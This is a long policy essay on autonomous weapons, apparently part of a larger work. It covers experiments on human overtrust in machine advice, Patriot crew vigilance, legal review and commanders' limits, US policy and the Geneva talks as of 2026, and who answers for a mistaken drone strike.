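In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how far people would defer to a robot whose advice was random. In the first experiment, 135 volunteers in a laboratory played the part of someone deciding on drone strikes. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, the volunteers saw eight grey pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each. Each picture was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say which it had carried. The robot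 agreed or disagreed at random. The volunteer answered again, and then chose whether to fire a missile.

The volunteers' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. They changed 58.3% of the answers that the robot disputed, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. In a second experiment, 423 people online changed 67.3% of the disputed answers, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing.

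The effect was almost as strong when the machine wasn't humanlike. In the online experiment, people deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements, and to a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box in 65.1%. The text box is much closer to what a drone operator would see.

When the robot agreed with volunteers, they almost always kept their answer and became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Their confidence should not have changed, because the robot would have agreed half the time whatever they said. An operator who already thinks a tractor is a tank could likewise become more confident when she sees a score of 0.94.

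"Overtrust" is a slightly harsh word for what the volunteers did. They never found out which of their answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that the robot was useless. The robot had told them it could be wrong, but not how often. Most were unsure of their own memory, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It is reasonable to defer to a better judge when in doubt. They also used some judgment, since they were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. The experiments are good evidence that people will follow a machine when they aren't told its error rate, but weaker evidence that they would ignore the error rate if they knew it.

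An earlier experiment gave people some evidence that the machine was faulty. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how 42 volunteers, mostly students, followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room while a hidden researcher steered it. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For several, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by, and they all went that way.

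The volunteers questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports more innocent explanations. The volunteers may have realised that there was no real fire, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room might also still know where the exits are. But a drone crew could reason in much the same way, and decide that the machine's mistake with a tractor the day before has no bearing on its current target.

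### Whether soldiers behave differently

Most of these volunteers were civilians with no experience of the task, but experience with automation doesn't necessarily make people more sceptical. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how knowledge about AI affects people's reliance on its advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a one-day course on AI could increase their trust in it without helping them judge when that trust is deserved.

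*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The paper calls this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and concludes that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce the risk. This is encouraging, and it is the closest evidence available on how soldiers would treat the example drone. But people at West Point differ from the public in age, education and how they were selected, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from training. Conditions in a classroom are also very different from those in a command post at four in the morning.

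*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer study, in which 62 American cadets, with an average age of 19, worked for three months with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war in which saving more soldiers meant sacrificing more civilians, and chose one of five compromises. The adviser then recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, and afterwards recommended the opposite.

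Thirty cadets (48%) changed their choice after the first piece of advice, and 28 of those 30 changed it again after the second. The share who changed was 49% among cadets advised by the robot and 48% among those advised by the human. The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a real difference of 25 percentage points. It also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

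The dilemma had no correct answer, so the cadets' choices can't show whether they trusted the machine as much as it deserved. The choices do suggest that a machine's advice can still influence soldiers after they have worked with it for three months, and that the most recent advice has a strong effect. That matters if a drone's software suggests whether to accept the risk to bystanders as well as what an object is.

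It's hard to say how far these findings apply to combat, because combat differs from the experiments in ways that could have opposite effects. Soldiers know their equipment better than volunteers do, and their mistakes kill real people, which should make them more careful. But they are also tired, frightened and short of time. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stress makes people trust machines more, though they didn't test this. The evacuation study gives that idea some support, because people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency had stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes.

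The experiments also leave out boredom. Holbrook's robot disagreed with people in half of the rounds, and each person did only 12. An operator might watch the example drone select correctly for weeks before it makes a mistake. The experience of the Patriot crews is more useful as evidence about boredom than any of the experiments.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks there is no good answer if the crew's only job is to monitor the machine, because people can't realistically be expected to pay close attention for hours while nothing unusual happens.

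By his account, the damage builds up gradually. A long run of correct results convinces the crew that the system is always right, so they stop making checks they used to make. Because the machine does most of the work, they also lose track of the situation around them. When something goes wrong, they notice late and then have to work out what is happening before they can act. Over months and years they get less practice doing the job themselves, so their skill declines, as it has for pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls.

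A crew can have all the legal authority and technical means to stop an attack and still be unable to use them well. Hawley says that if a crew lacks adequate training, an automated weapon is in practice fully automatic, even with somebody at the controls.

The Army had made this worse. It came out of the 1991 Gulf War very pleased with the Patriot, then staffed it with less experienced crews and trained them less, probably in part because of a common belief that more automation means less need for expertise. Hawley argues that automation often increases that need, because a soldier who has to overrule a machine must know how it reaches its results as well as how to do the job without it.

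The training that remained was largely what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills". Crews learned a fixed procedure and passed if they carried it out correctly. Hawley thinks this made the crews "brittle" in the same way as the software, because both did well in situations somebody had planned for and badly in others.

He recommends training with "tough cases", hard or ambiguous situations that force soldiers to work out for themselves whether the machine is right. He also thinks trust should grow gradually through experience and always be tied to a particular situation. Crews have to learn when they can leave the system alone and when they need to look more closely. This is very close to what Lee and See mean by specificity.

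For the example drone, an instructor could collect 200 recorded selections, mixing easy cases with hard ones, such as tractors at sunset, an armoured ambulance, a frozen video picture and a map position that has drifted. The operator would approve or reject each one, say why, and then learn the answer. Holbrook's volunteers never learned the answers. The instructor should change the cases regularly so that crews don't memorise them.

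Some planted errors should also come without warning, in the fifth hour of a routine exercise, with no live weapon attached. An operator who knows she is being tested will look harder than usual. The difference between her scores in announced and unannounced trials would roughly measure how much less attentive she is on an ordinary day.

By 2017, when Hawley wrote his account, the Army had accepted that the Patriot could be wrong, and it was teaching crews how to question the system's classifications. But it hadn't made the training much longer, and its personnel system still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became really proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when something unexpected happened.

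Hawley bases his case on what he observed over his career and on other people's research. He gives no figures to show that crews who train on tough cases catch more errors. He does have a good record, though. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about its use of the automatic mode, and one of the lead specialists in the inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Hawley says that researchers in his field are good at predicting what kinds of mistakes people will make, but very bad at predicting when or how often.

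Changes to the screen might help as well. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask for it. Measures like these reduced overtrust in an experiment about planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's volunteers had already given an answer and rated their confidence before the robot spoke, and they still changed more than half of the answers it disputed. Committing to an answer first is probably not enough, and an operator may also have to point to what she saw, such as the tracks or the turret, before the score appears. She could do this while the drone is searching, but she wouldn't have time during a dive.

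### Too little trust

An operator who rejects every proposed attack will never approve a wrong one, but the enemy's tanks will survive and may kill people on her own side. Her commander might use artillery instead, which could be more dangerous to the villagers than the drone.

Soldiers may give up on a useful machine after seeing it fail once. Robinette, Howard and Wagner had found that a robot could lose much of people's trust after a single mistake. In a later study (2016), they tested ways to restore that trust with 319 people in a simulated office evacuation. The robot apologised, promised to do better, or gave people more reasons to trust it. Each method could restore trust if the robot used it when it next asked people to follow it, but not straight after the mistake.

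For a weapon, this result is more a warning than a method to copy. An apology or a promise doesn't make a robot any better at finding the exit, so if people trust it more afterwards, their trust may match its ability less well than before. After the example drone attacks a tractor, its makers should tell the crew what caused the attack, what they have corrected and how the drone performed in new tests with tractors. If they have corrected nothing, the crew's lower trust may be justified.

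Distrust does the most harm when operators have no time to check the machine's decisions. Hawley criticizes the Patriot's automatic mode, but he thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. Operators who insisted on examining each missile would be overwhelmed.

In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019), then a U.S. Navy commander studying at the Naval War College, makes the same case with an imagined attack on an American destroyer near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. The ship's Aegis system can defend it automatically, but the crew have set it to wait for permission, as is normal in peacetime. By the time the alarm sounds, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away, and the ship is lost.

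Montgomery wrote this fictional story to support her view that the armed forces should learn to trust such systems more, but it does show that the right amount of caution depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a commander considers a wrong strike by the example drone nine times as bad as a missed tank. The operator should then approve an attack only if the target is more than 90% likely to be a tank, because at 90% the expected harm of attacking equals the expected benefit.

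Suppose that a missile would kill 300 sailors and that shooting down a friendly jet would kill two people. If lives were all that mattered, the ship should fire at anything with more than about a 0.7% chance of being a missile (2 divided by 302). This calculation leaves out the ship's other defences and the law, and no navy would want its crews to use such a rule. But it helps explain why a crew may fire at an object that they believe is probably friendly, even if they trust the machine exactly as much as it deserves. It also means that we can learn little from defensive systems about how quickly people should approve attacks by a drone that can fly home instead.

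### Trusted to do what

Every measure described so far relies on someone's judgement of which selections are correct. An operator who approves all the armoured vehicles and rejects all the tractors gets a perfect score, even if the vehicles' crews are trying to surrender or her government had no right to start the war.

*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), a study of American, British and Australian military documents, argues that this is a wider problem with talk of trust. The documents discuss at length how to make military AI trustworthy, but say much less about whom the armed forces will use it against, or for what purpose. They treat trust as a condition for bringing the technology into service. Britain's defence AI strategy, for example, says the immediate challenge is to ensure that ethical issues and questions of trust "do not impede" the legitimate development of AI. The Australian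 navy says that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities", as though the trust were already settled. Some American and Australian documents also suggest that adversaries will care less about trust or ethics.

The study doesn't claim to show that this language has changed any military decision, and some of the American documents call for a level of trust that fits what a system can do, as Lee and See would want. An army could also ask both questions. But the criticism still matters, because no test of an operator can measure whether her commander is sending the drone to attack the right people. If the targets are the wrong people, an operator who trusts an excellent classifier as much as it deserves will only help to kill more of them.

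## The commander's decision, its limits and who answers for a death

An operator doesn't choose what the example drone is for. By the time she types in the search area, lawyers have reviewed the weapon, senior officials have approved it and a commander has decided to send it. Any of them could have refused. They also have to rely on each other, because the commander never sees the pictures used to train the drone and the lawyers aren't in the field.

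### From legal review to launch

Lawyers first ask whether an army could lawfully use the weapon for its intended job. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires most countries to review new weapons in this way. The United States never ratified it but has similar rules of its own. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before soldiers receive the weapon.

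Anews summarises the law of war as requiring attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Lawyers can't check an attack against these rules years before anyone plans it, but they can state the conditions under which a commander could obey them. For the example drone, a useful review might conclude that an army may use software version 3.2 against armoured vehicles in open country, in daylight and dry weather, at least 500 metres from any house, for flights of up to ten minutes. A commander who wanted to launch the same drone at dusk would then have to go back to the lawyers.

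Senior officials also have to approve the weapon. The example drone would need the agreement of two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. At the second approval, they must verify that testers tried it under realistic conditions, including enemy interference; that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves; and that somebody will watch for changes that could make it fail. The directive tells officials to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but sets no maximum error rate. It adds that reducing them doesn't mean never attacking anything.

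The Pentagon's main exemption from this senior review is for supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. It would probably cover Patriot and Aegis, the systems involved in most of the well-documented accidents. The exemption makes some sense, because a crew is watching and an attack may leave no time for a slower response. But Hawley's account of the Patriot crews suggests that crews often supervise these weapons poorly.

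In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the armed services would still have to get a separate legal review. Outsiders can't tell how often officials refuse approval or waive the review, because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

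The commander then decides whether to use the drone on a particular day, and within what limits. One limit is the type of target, but he can't order the example drone to spare ambulances, so he has to keep them out of its way by choosing the area and time.

In HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, gives an example of why the area matters. A weapon that searches for enemy radars might explode on one mounted on a structure that civilians also use. Gisel adds that an enemy soldier may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires, and the law then protects him. A ten-minute flight leaves less time for this than a forty-minute one, though a soldier can surrender in seconds.

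A limit on the number of attacks gives people a chance to discover that they were wrong. Suppose a commander has 40 drones and believes that 1% of their attacks will hit the wrong thing, when the true figure is 50%. If he launches all 40 at once, he should expect about 20 to hit the wrong thing. If he launches five and waits for pictures of what they hit, there is a 97% chance that at least one hit the wrong thing (1 − 0.5⁵), and he can stop there. The pause helps only if the drones or another aircraft can send back pictures.

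The commander also has to know whether anyone can call off an attack. The operator of the example drone has a margin of about two seconds during the dive, so the commander should probably plan as if nobody can.

The written order should list the conditions for stopping the whole operation, since people in the middle of an operation easily find reasons to continue. These conditions might include rain, a lost video link, two position estimates that disagree, a report of civilians in the area, or a single attack on something other than an armoured vehicle. The order should also name a person who can stop the launches without asking permission.

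Finally, before launch, someone has to record the settings, the age of the last scout's report and the commander's reasons for accepting the risk, because after a death people tend to misremember what they knew beforehand.

### The same drone in a different place

Over farmland, the classifier selected 99 wrong objects along with 95 armoured vehicles, so about 51% of its selections were wrong. Suppose the commander instead sends drones with this classifier to a depot with 100 armoured vehicles and only 100 other objects. At the same detection and false alarm rates, it would select 95 armoured vehicles and one other object, so about 1% of its selections would be wrong.

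The drone uses the same classifier in both places, so calling it trustworthy means little without saying where, when and against what. A commander could reasonably rely on it at the depot in the morning but be reckless to rely on it over the farmland that afternoon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence AI, likewise defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions".

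The estimate of one wrong selection is unreliable, partly because it is an average. If the errors are independent, there is a 37% chance of no wrong selection among the 100 other objects and a 26% chance of two or more. If all 100 are the same model of lorry, the errors won't be independent, and the classifier might select none of them or nearly all.

The 1% also comes from tests. If testers saw three false alarms among 300 objects, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6%, even if the depot were just like the test range. And the depot may have changed since the commander last had news of it:

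| What is different at the depot | Correct selections | Wrong selections | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 1 | 1% |
| Poor light raises the false alarm rate to 5% | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| 90 of the armoured vehicles have left | 9 or 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 900 more civilian vehicles have arrived | 95 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 of the armoured vehicles are ambulances | 90 | 6 | 6% |

These changes can combine. If 90 armoured vehicles have left and the light is poor, about a third of the selections are wrong. In the row with ambulances, five of the six wrong selections come from the target profile rather than classifier errors.

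Longer flights also increase the chance of a mistake, because drones may fly over the same lorry many times. If each of ten passes carried an independent 1% chance of a mistake, the classifier would wrongly select about 10% of the lorries at least once. In practice it would tend to give the same result for the same lorry, so the figure should be between 1% and 10%.

The letter from the Office of Senator Gallego warns that adversaries could deliberately cause an accident with a hastily fielded weapon, hoping that the host country would restrict American forces. Such an enemy would look for the conditions in which the classifier fails and try to create them near civilians or allied troops.

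Even if the estimate is right, the commander still has to decide whether the attack is worth it. The one wrong selection could be an empty lorry or a bus with forty people in it, and some of the 95 correct attacks might kill bystanders.

### American rules in December 2026

Directive 3000.09 still appears to be the main American policy on autonomous weapons. NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. News coverage up to December doesn't seem to mention a published revision, though the Pentagon may have issued one quietly.

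NSPM-11 leaves most of the update's content to the Pentagon. The White House wants both rapid deployment and AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It doesn't explain what should happen when testing a weapon well would delay its deployment.

A revision could also change the requirement that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 edition for keeping this phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. The wording doesn't settle whether the example drone meets the requirement. An official could argue that it does because people choose its search area, time limit and threshold. A critic could reply that nobody judges the particular vehicle it hits.

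In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. It did not announce the revision, which Bloomberg described in June in an article carried by NDTV. The doctrine says that people currently initiate actions, but that in future AI may initiate them while people monitor. It says the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for the effects in their area whatever automated tools they use.

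This passage, from a chapter on the future of targeting, is a forecast and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If that is accurate, the American armed forces are not yet using AI as the example drone does, though the doctrine suggests that some of their planners expect to. Doing so would move people into the monitoring role that the Patriot crews found difficult.

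A separate memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones suggests what faster approval looks like. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials must treat delays as an operational risk and give written reasons if they refuse a request. Faster reviews aren't necessarily worse, especially if officials reuse good test data. But if only a refusal needs written reasons, a busy official has a small incentive to approve.

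### The talks in Geneva

Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. States meeting in Geneva disagree about whether to add rules written specifically for them, and whether those rules should be binding.

The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They met for a week in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

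Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the final night. A majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft wording was only to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3.30 both had been removed, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold favours a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States, which he says had been weakening the text for months. His account of the outcome matches the news reports.

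A group of government experts now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier. In August the ICRC (2026) had praised the experts' draft report but said it still lacked several critical elements. According to Løvold, the experts then adopted a much weaker version.

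Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. In earlier rounds, both Russia and the United States argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. They are right that a careless attack on a tractor is already unlawful. But existing law leaves each army to judge how unpredictable a weapon can be, and armies rarely publish their reviews. A treaty that limited targets, areas and flight times would give outsiders something definite to check. It would do much less if Russia and the United States refused to join, which is the best argument for continuing to look for wording they'll accept.

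### Anthropic's refusal

Suppliers can set limits too. Anthropic, an American AI company, provided models for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran, but refused to supply them for fully autonomous weapons. NDTV reports that the company said the technology wasn't yet reliable enough and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Just Security dates the dispute with the Pentagon to February 2026.

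Good enough test results should eventually end a refusal based on doubts about reliability, at least for some uses, but no test result could end one based on the belief that a person should always make the final decision.

A company that builds a model probably knows more about how it fails than the officers who buy it, which is a good reason to take its warnings seriously. But nobody elected the company, and the Pentagon may buy a less reliable model from someone else. The White House is also worried about suppliers interfering with AI that soldiers depend on. NSPM-11 directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable such a system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum, which doesn't name Anthropic, also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

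The worry about interference is reasonable, because a drone that its maker could switch off in mid-flight would be dangerous. But that worry isn't a reason to object to a company that openly declines to sell its model for a particular use before anyone depends on the model.

Anthropic's refusal wouldn't have stopped anyone building the example drone, whose classifier is far simpler than Anthropic's models.

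### The responsibility gap

Suppose a drone at the depot attacks a civilian lorry and kills the driver. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if a weapon is autonomous enough, nobody can fairly be blamed for such a death. He thought this made it wrong to use the weapon. In his view, an army fights justly only if somebody can answer for the people it kills, because that is the least it owes its enemies.

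Sparrow considered whether the weapon's designers, the commander or the machine might be responsible for a death. The designers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, and they can't predict what it will do once it has learned from experience. The commander sent the weapon but didn't pick the target, because the weapon did that. Sparrow argued that we can hold the machine responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to involve some kind of suffering. An army can scrap a drone or retrain its classifier, but neither is punishment if the drone feels nothing.

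Consciousness therefore matters more here than it did for reliance. A commander can predict a machine that has no experiences, but can't punish it.

Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers. Their commanders don't fully control them, but they are too young to bear full responsibility themselves.

One reply is that commanders answer for the effects they can foresee, and they can foresee a rate of mistakes without knowing who the victims will be. Someone who fires into a crowd with his eyes shut still answers for the death, even though he didn't choose the victim. The commander at the depot expected about one wrong selection and launched anyway, so he has to justify accepting that risk.

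Sparrow anticipated a comparison with artillery, whose shells sometimes land in the wrong place. He thought the comparison becomes less convincing as weapons choose more of their own targets, because the commander would be answering for decisions he didn't make. It still seems fair for the example drone. Gunners know roughly how widely their shells scatter, and good tests give a commander a similar idea of how often the classifier is wrong. If nobody has tested the drone in conditions like those at the depot, the commander lacks that knowledge, but he is to blame for launching it anyway.

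In the remaining cases, everyone took proper care and the drone still made a mistake nobody could have expected. Probably no one deserves punishment then, just as no one may deserve it when a well-maintained rifle bursts. The driver's family still deserve an explanation and compensation, and a government can provide both without finding a culprit. This answer is less satisfying when an army launches 100,000 drones a year, because somebody must have accepted the total number of deaths.

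Criminal law also covers fewer cases than the moral argument. Many war crimes require intent or knowledge, so a court might acquit a commander who was merely careless. Governments can discipline officers for negligence in some of these cases.

Another reply is that what looks like the machine's own decision is really the result of earlier decisions by the people who designed, programmed and deployed it, as Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018). This fits the example drone well, because people chose its training pictures, threshold and search area, and it doesn't learn during a flight. The argument fits less well if a machine keeps learning after launch, although people also decided to let it learn.

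The difficulty is that hundreds of people may have made those decisions, each with a small share of the blame. Marcus Schulzke's *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) points to the chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people at different levels. An army could make this concrete by naming, before the first launch, who answers for each decision:

| Decision | Who answers for it | When they would be at fault |
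|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and target profile | The maker and the officials who bought the drone | They knew that nobody had tested it on ambulances, and kept quiet |
| Conditions of use | The reviewers and senior officials | They approved flights at dusk without any tests at dusk |
| Area, time and number of attacks | The commander | He relied on an old report, or ignored the approved conditions |
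| Calling off an attack | The operator | She saw the mistake in time, had a working link and did nothing |

### Blaming the nearest operator

Without a list like this, the blame may go to whoever was closest to the controls. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish warns that an operator who had little control over an accident can still absorb the blame for it, which protects the technology and its makers.

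The Uber crash in Arizona shows how unevenly criminal liability can fall. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber shared the blame because of how it had set up the car's braking and supervised her.

An army could make the problem worse by keeping a person "in the loop" who has no real chance of stopping a wrong attack. Investigators can check for this by showing the video the operator saw, with the same delay, to twenty trained operators who don't know how it ends. If eighteen stop the attack, the operator on duty probably made an avoidable mistake, but if only one does, investigators should look at whoever designed the procedure.

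### What an investigation needs

Investigators need the drone's mission file, which contains the operator's settings, and an accurately timed log of its positions, scores and commands. These records can distinguish the causes of deaths that look identical on the ground. A score of 0.94 for a tractor suggests a fault in the classifier, while a high score for an armoured ambulance suggests a problem with the target profile. If the log shows a tank but the crater is thirty metres from it, the drone missed. If the boundary surrounds a market, someone has to explain why it was set there.

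The software version matters because an update may have changed the scores since the last tests. The army should keep an exact copy of every version and record which drones carried it. It can also store a hash of each copy, which is a short code calculated from the file. Altering the file changes the code, so investigators can confirm that they're testing the same software the drone was running.

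A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This record could help investigators trace a fault to AI-written code, but they would still need to know which version of the software was on the drone.

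Investigators can use wreckage to check the army's own records, as the Ukrainian experts did at Zaporizhzhia. It can show, for example, whether the drone had a working antenna or a faulty fuse. Investigators should also talk to witnesses and collect their videos, because the drone's camera recorded only what was in front of it. They need the legal review, test reports and scouts' reports to learn why anyone thought the drone was safe. The unit that launched the drone shouldn't hold the only copy of any of this evidence.

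### When permission should lapse

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. These are the right things to check, but someone has to decide what counts as substantial. The American memorandum on counter-drone weapons has a similar weakness, because the armed services repeat a safety review only if a material change creates a new risk. With a classifier, they may not know whether a change has created a new risk until they repeat the tests. Permission to use the drone should therefore be suspended after any retraining until testers have rerun the old tests and compared the results.

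It should also lapse on a fixed date, such as the end of the season in which the tests took place. The people who want to keep using the drone then have to show that the evidence still applies. Without a fixed date, the drone stays in use until someone proves that the evidence no longer applies.

A wrong attack should at least suspend permission, though it doesn't prove that the original estimate was wrong. If 1% of attacks go wrong, the chance of at least one wrong attack in 50 is 39%, of two or more about 9%, and of three or more about 1.4%. A commander could reasonably pause after one wrong attack and resume if investigators find nothing new, but after a second, withdraw the drone until someone has retested it. During a war even a pause may lead to deaths, so he should decide on the rule before he needs it.

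None of this works unless somebody counts the mistaken attacks. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which are for identifying targets. Officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon office that helps teach the department's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten positions.

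Jamming makes mistaken strikes harder to count, since a drone that loses its link can't report what it hit. An army should record the results of these strikes as unknown rather than assume they were correct. If it can't find out what most of its drones are hitting, it no longer has evidence that they are as accurate as they were in the tests, and it should stop launching them until it has that evidence.
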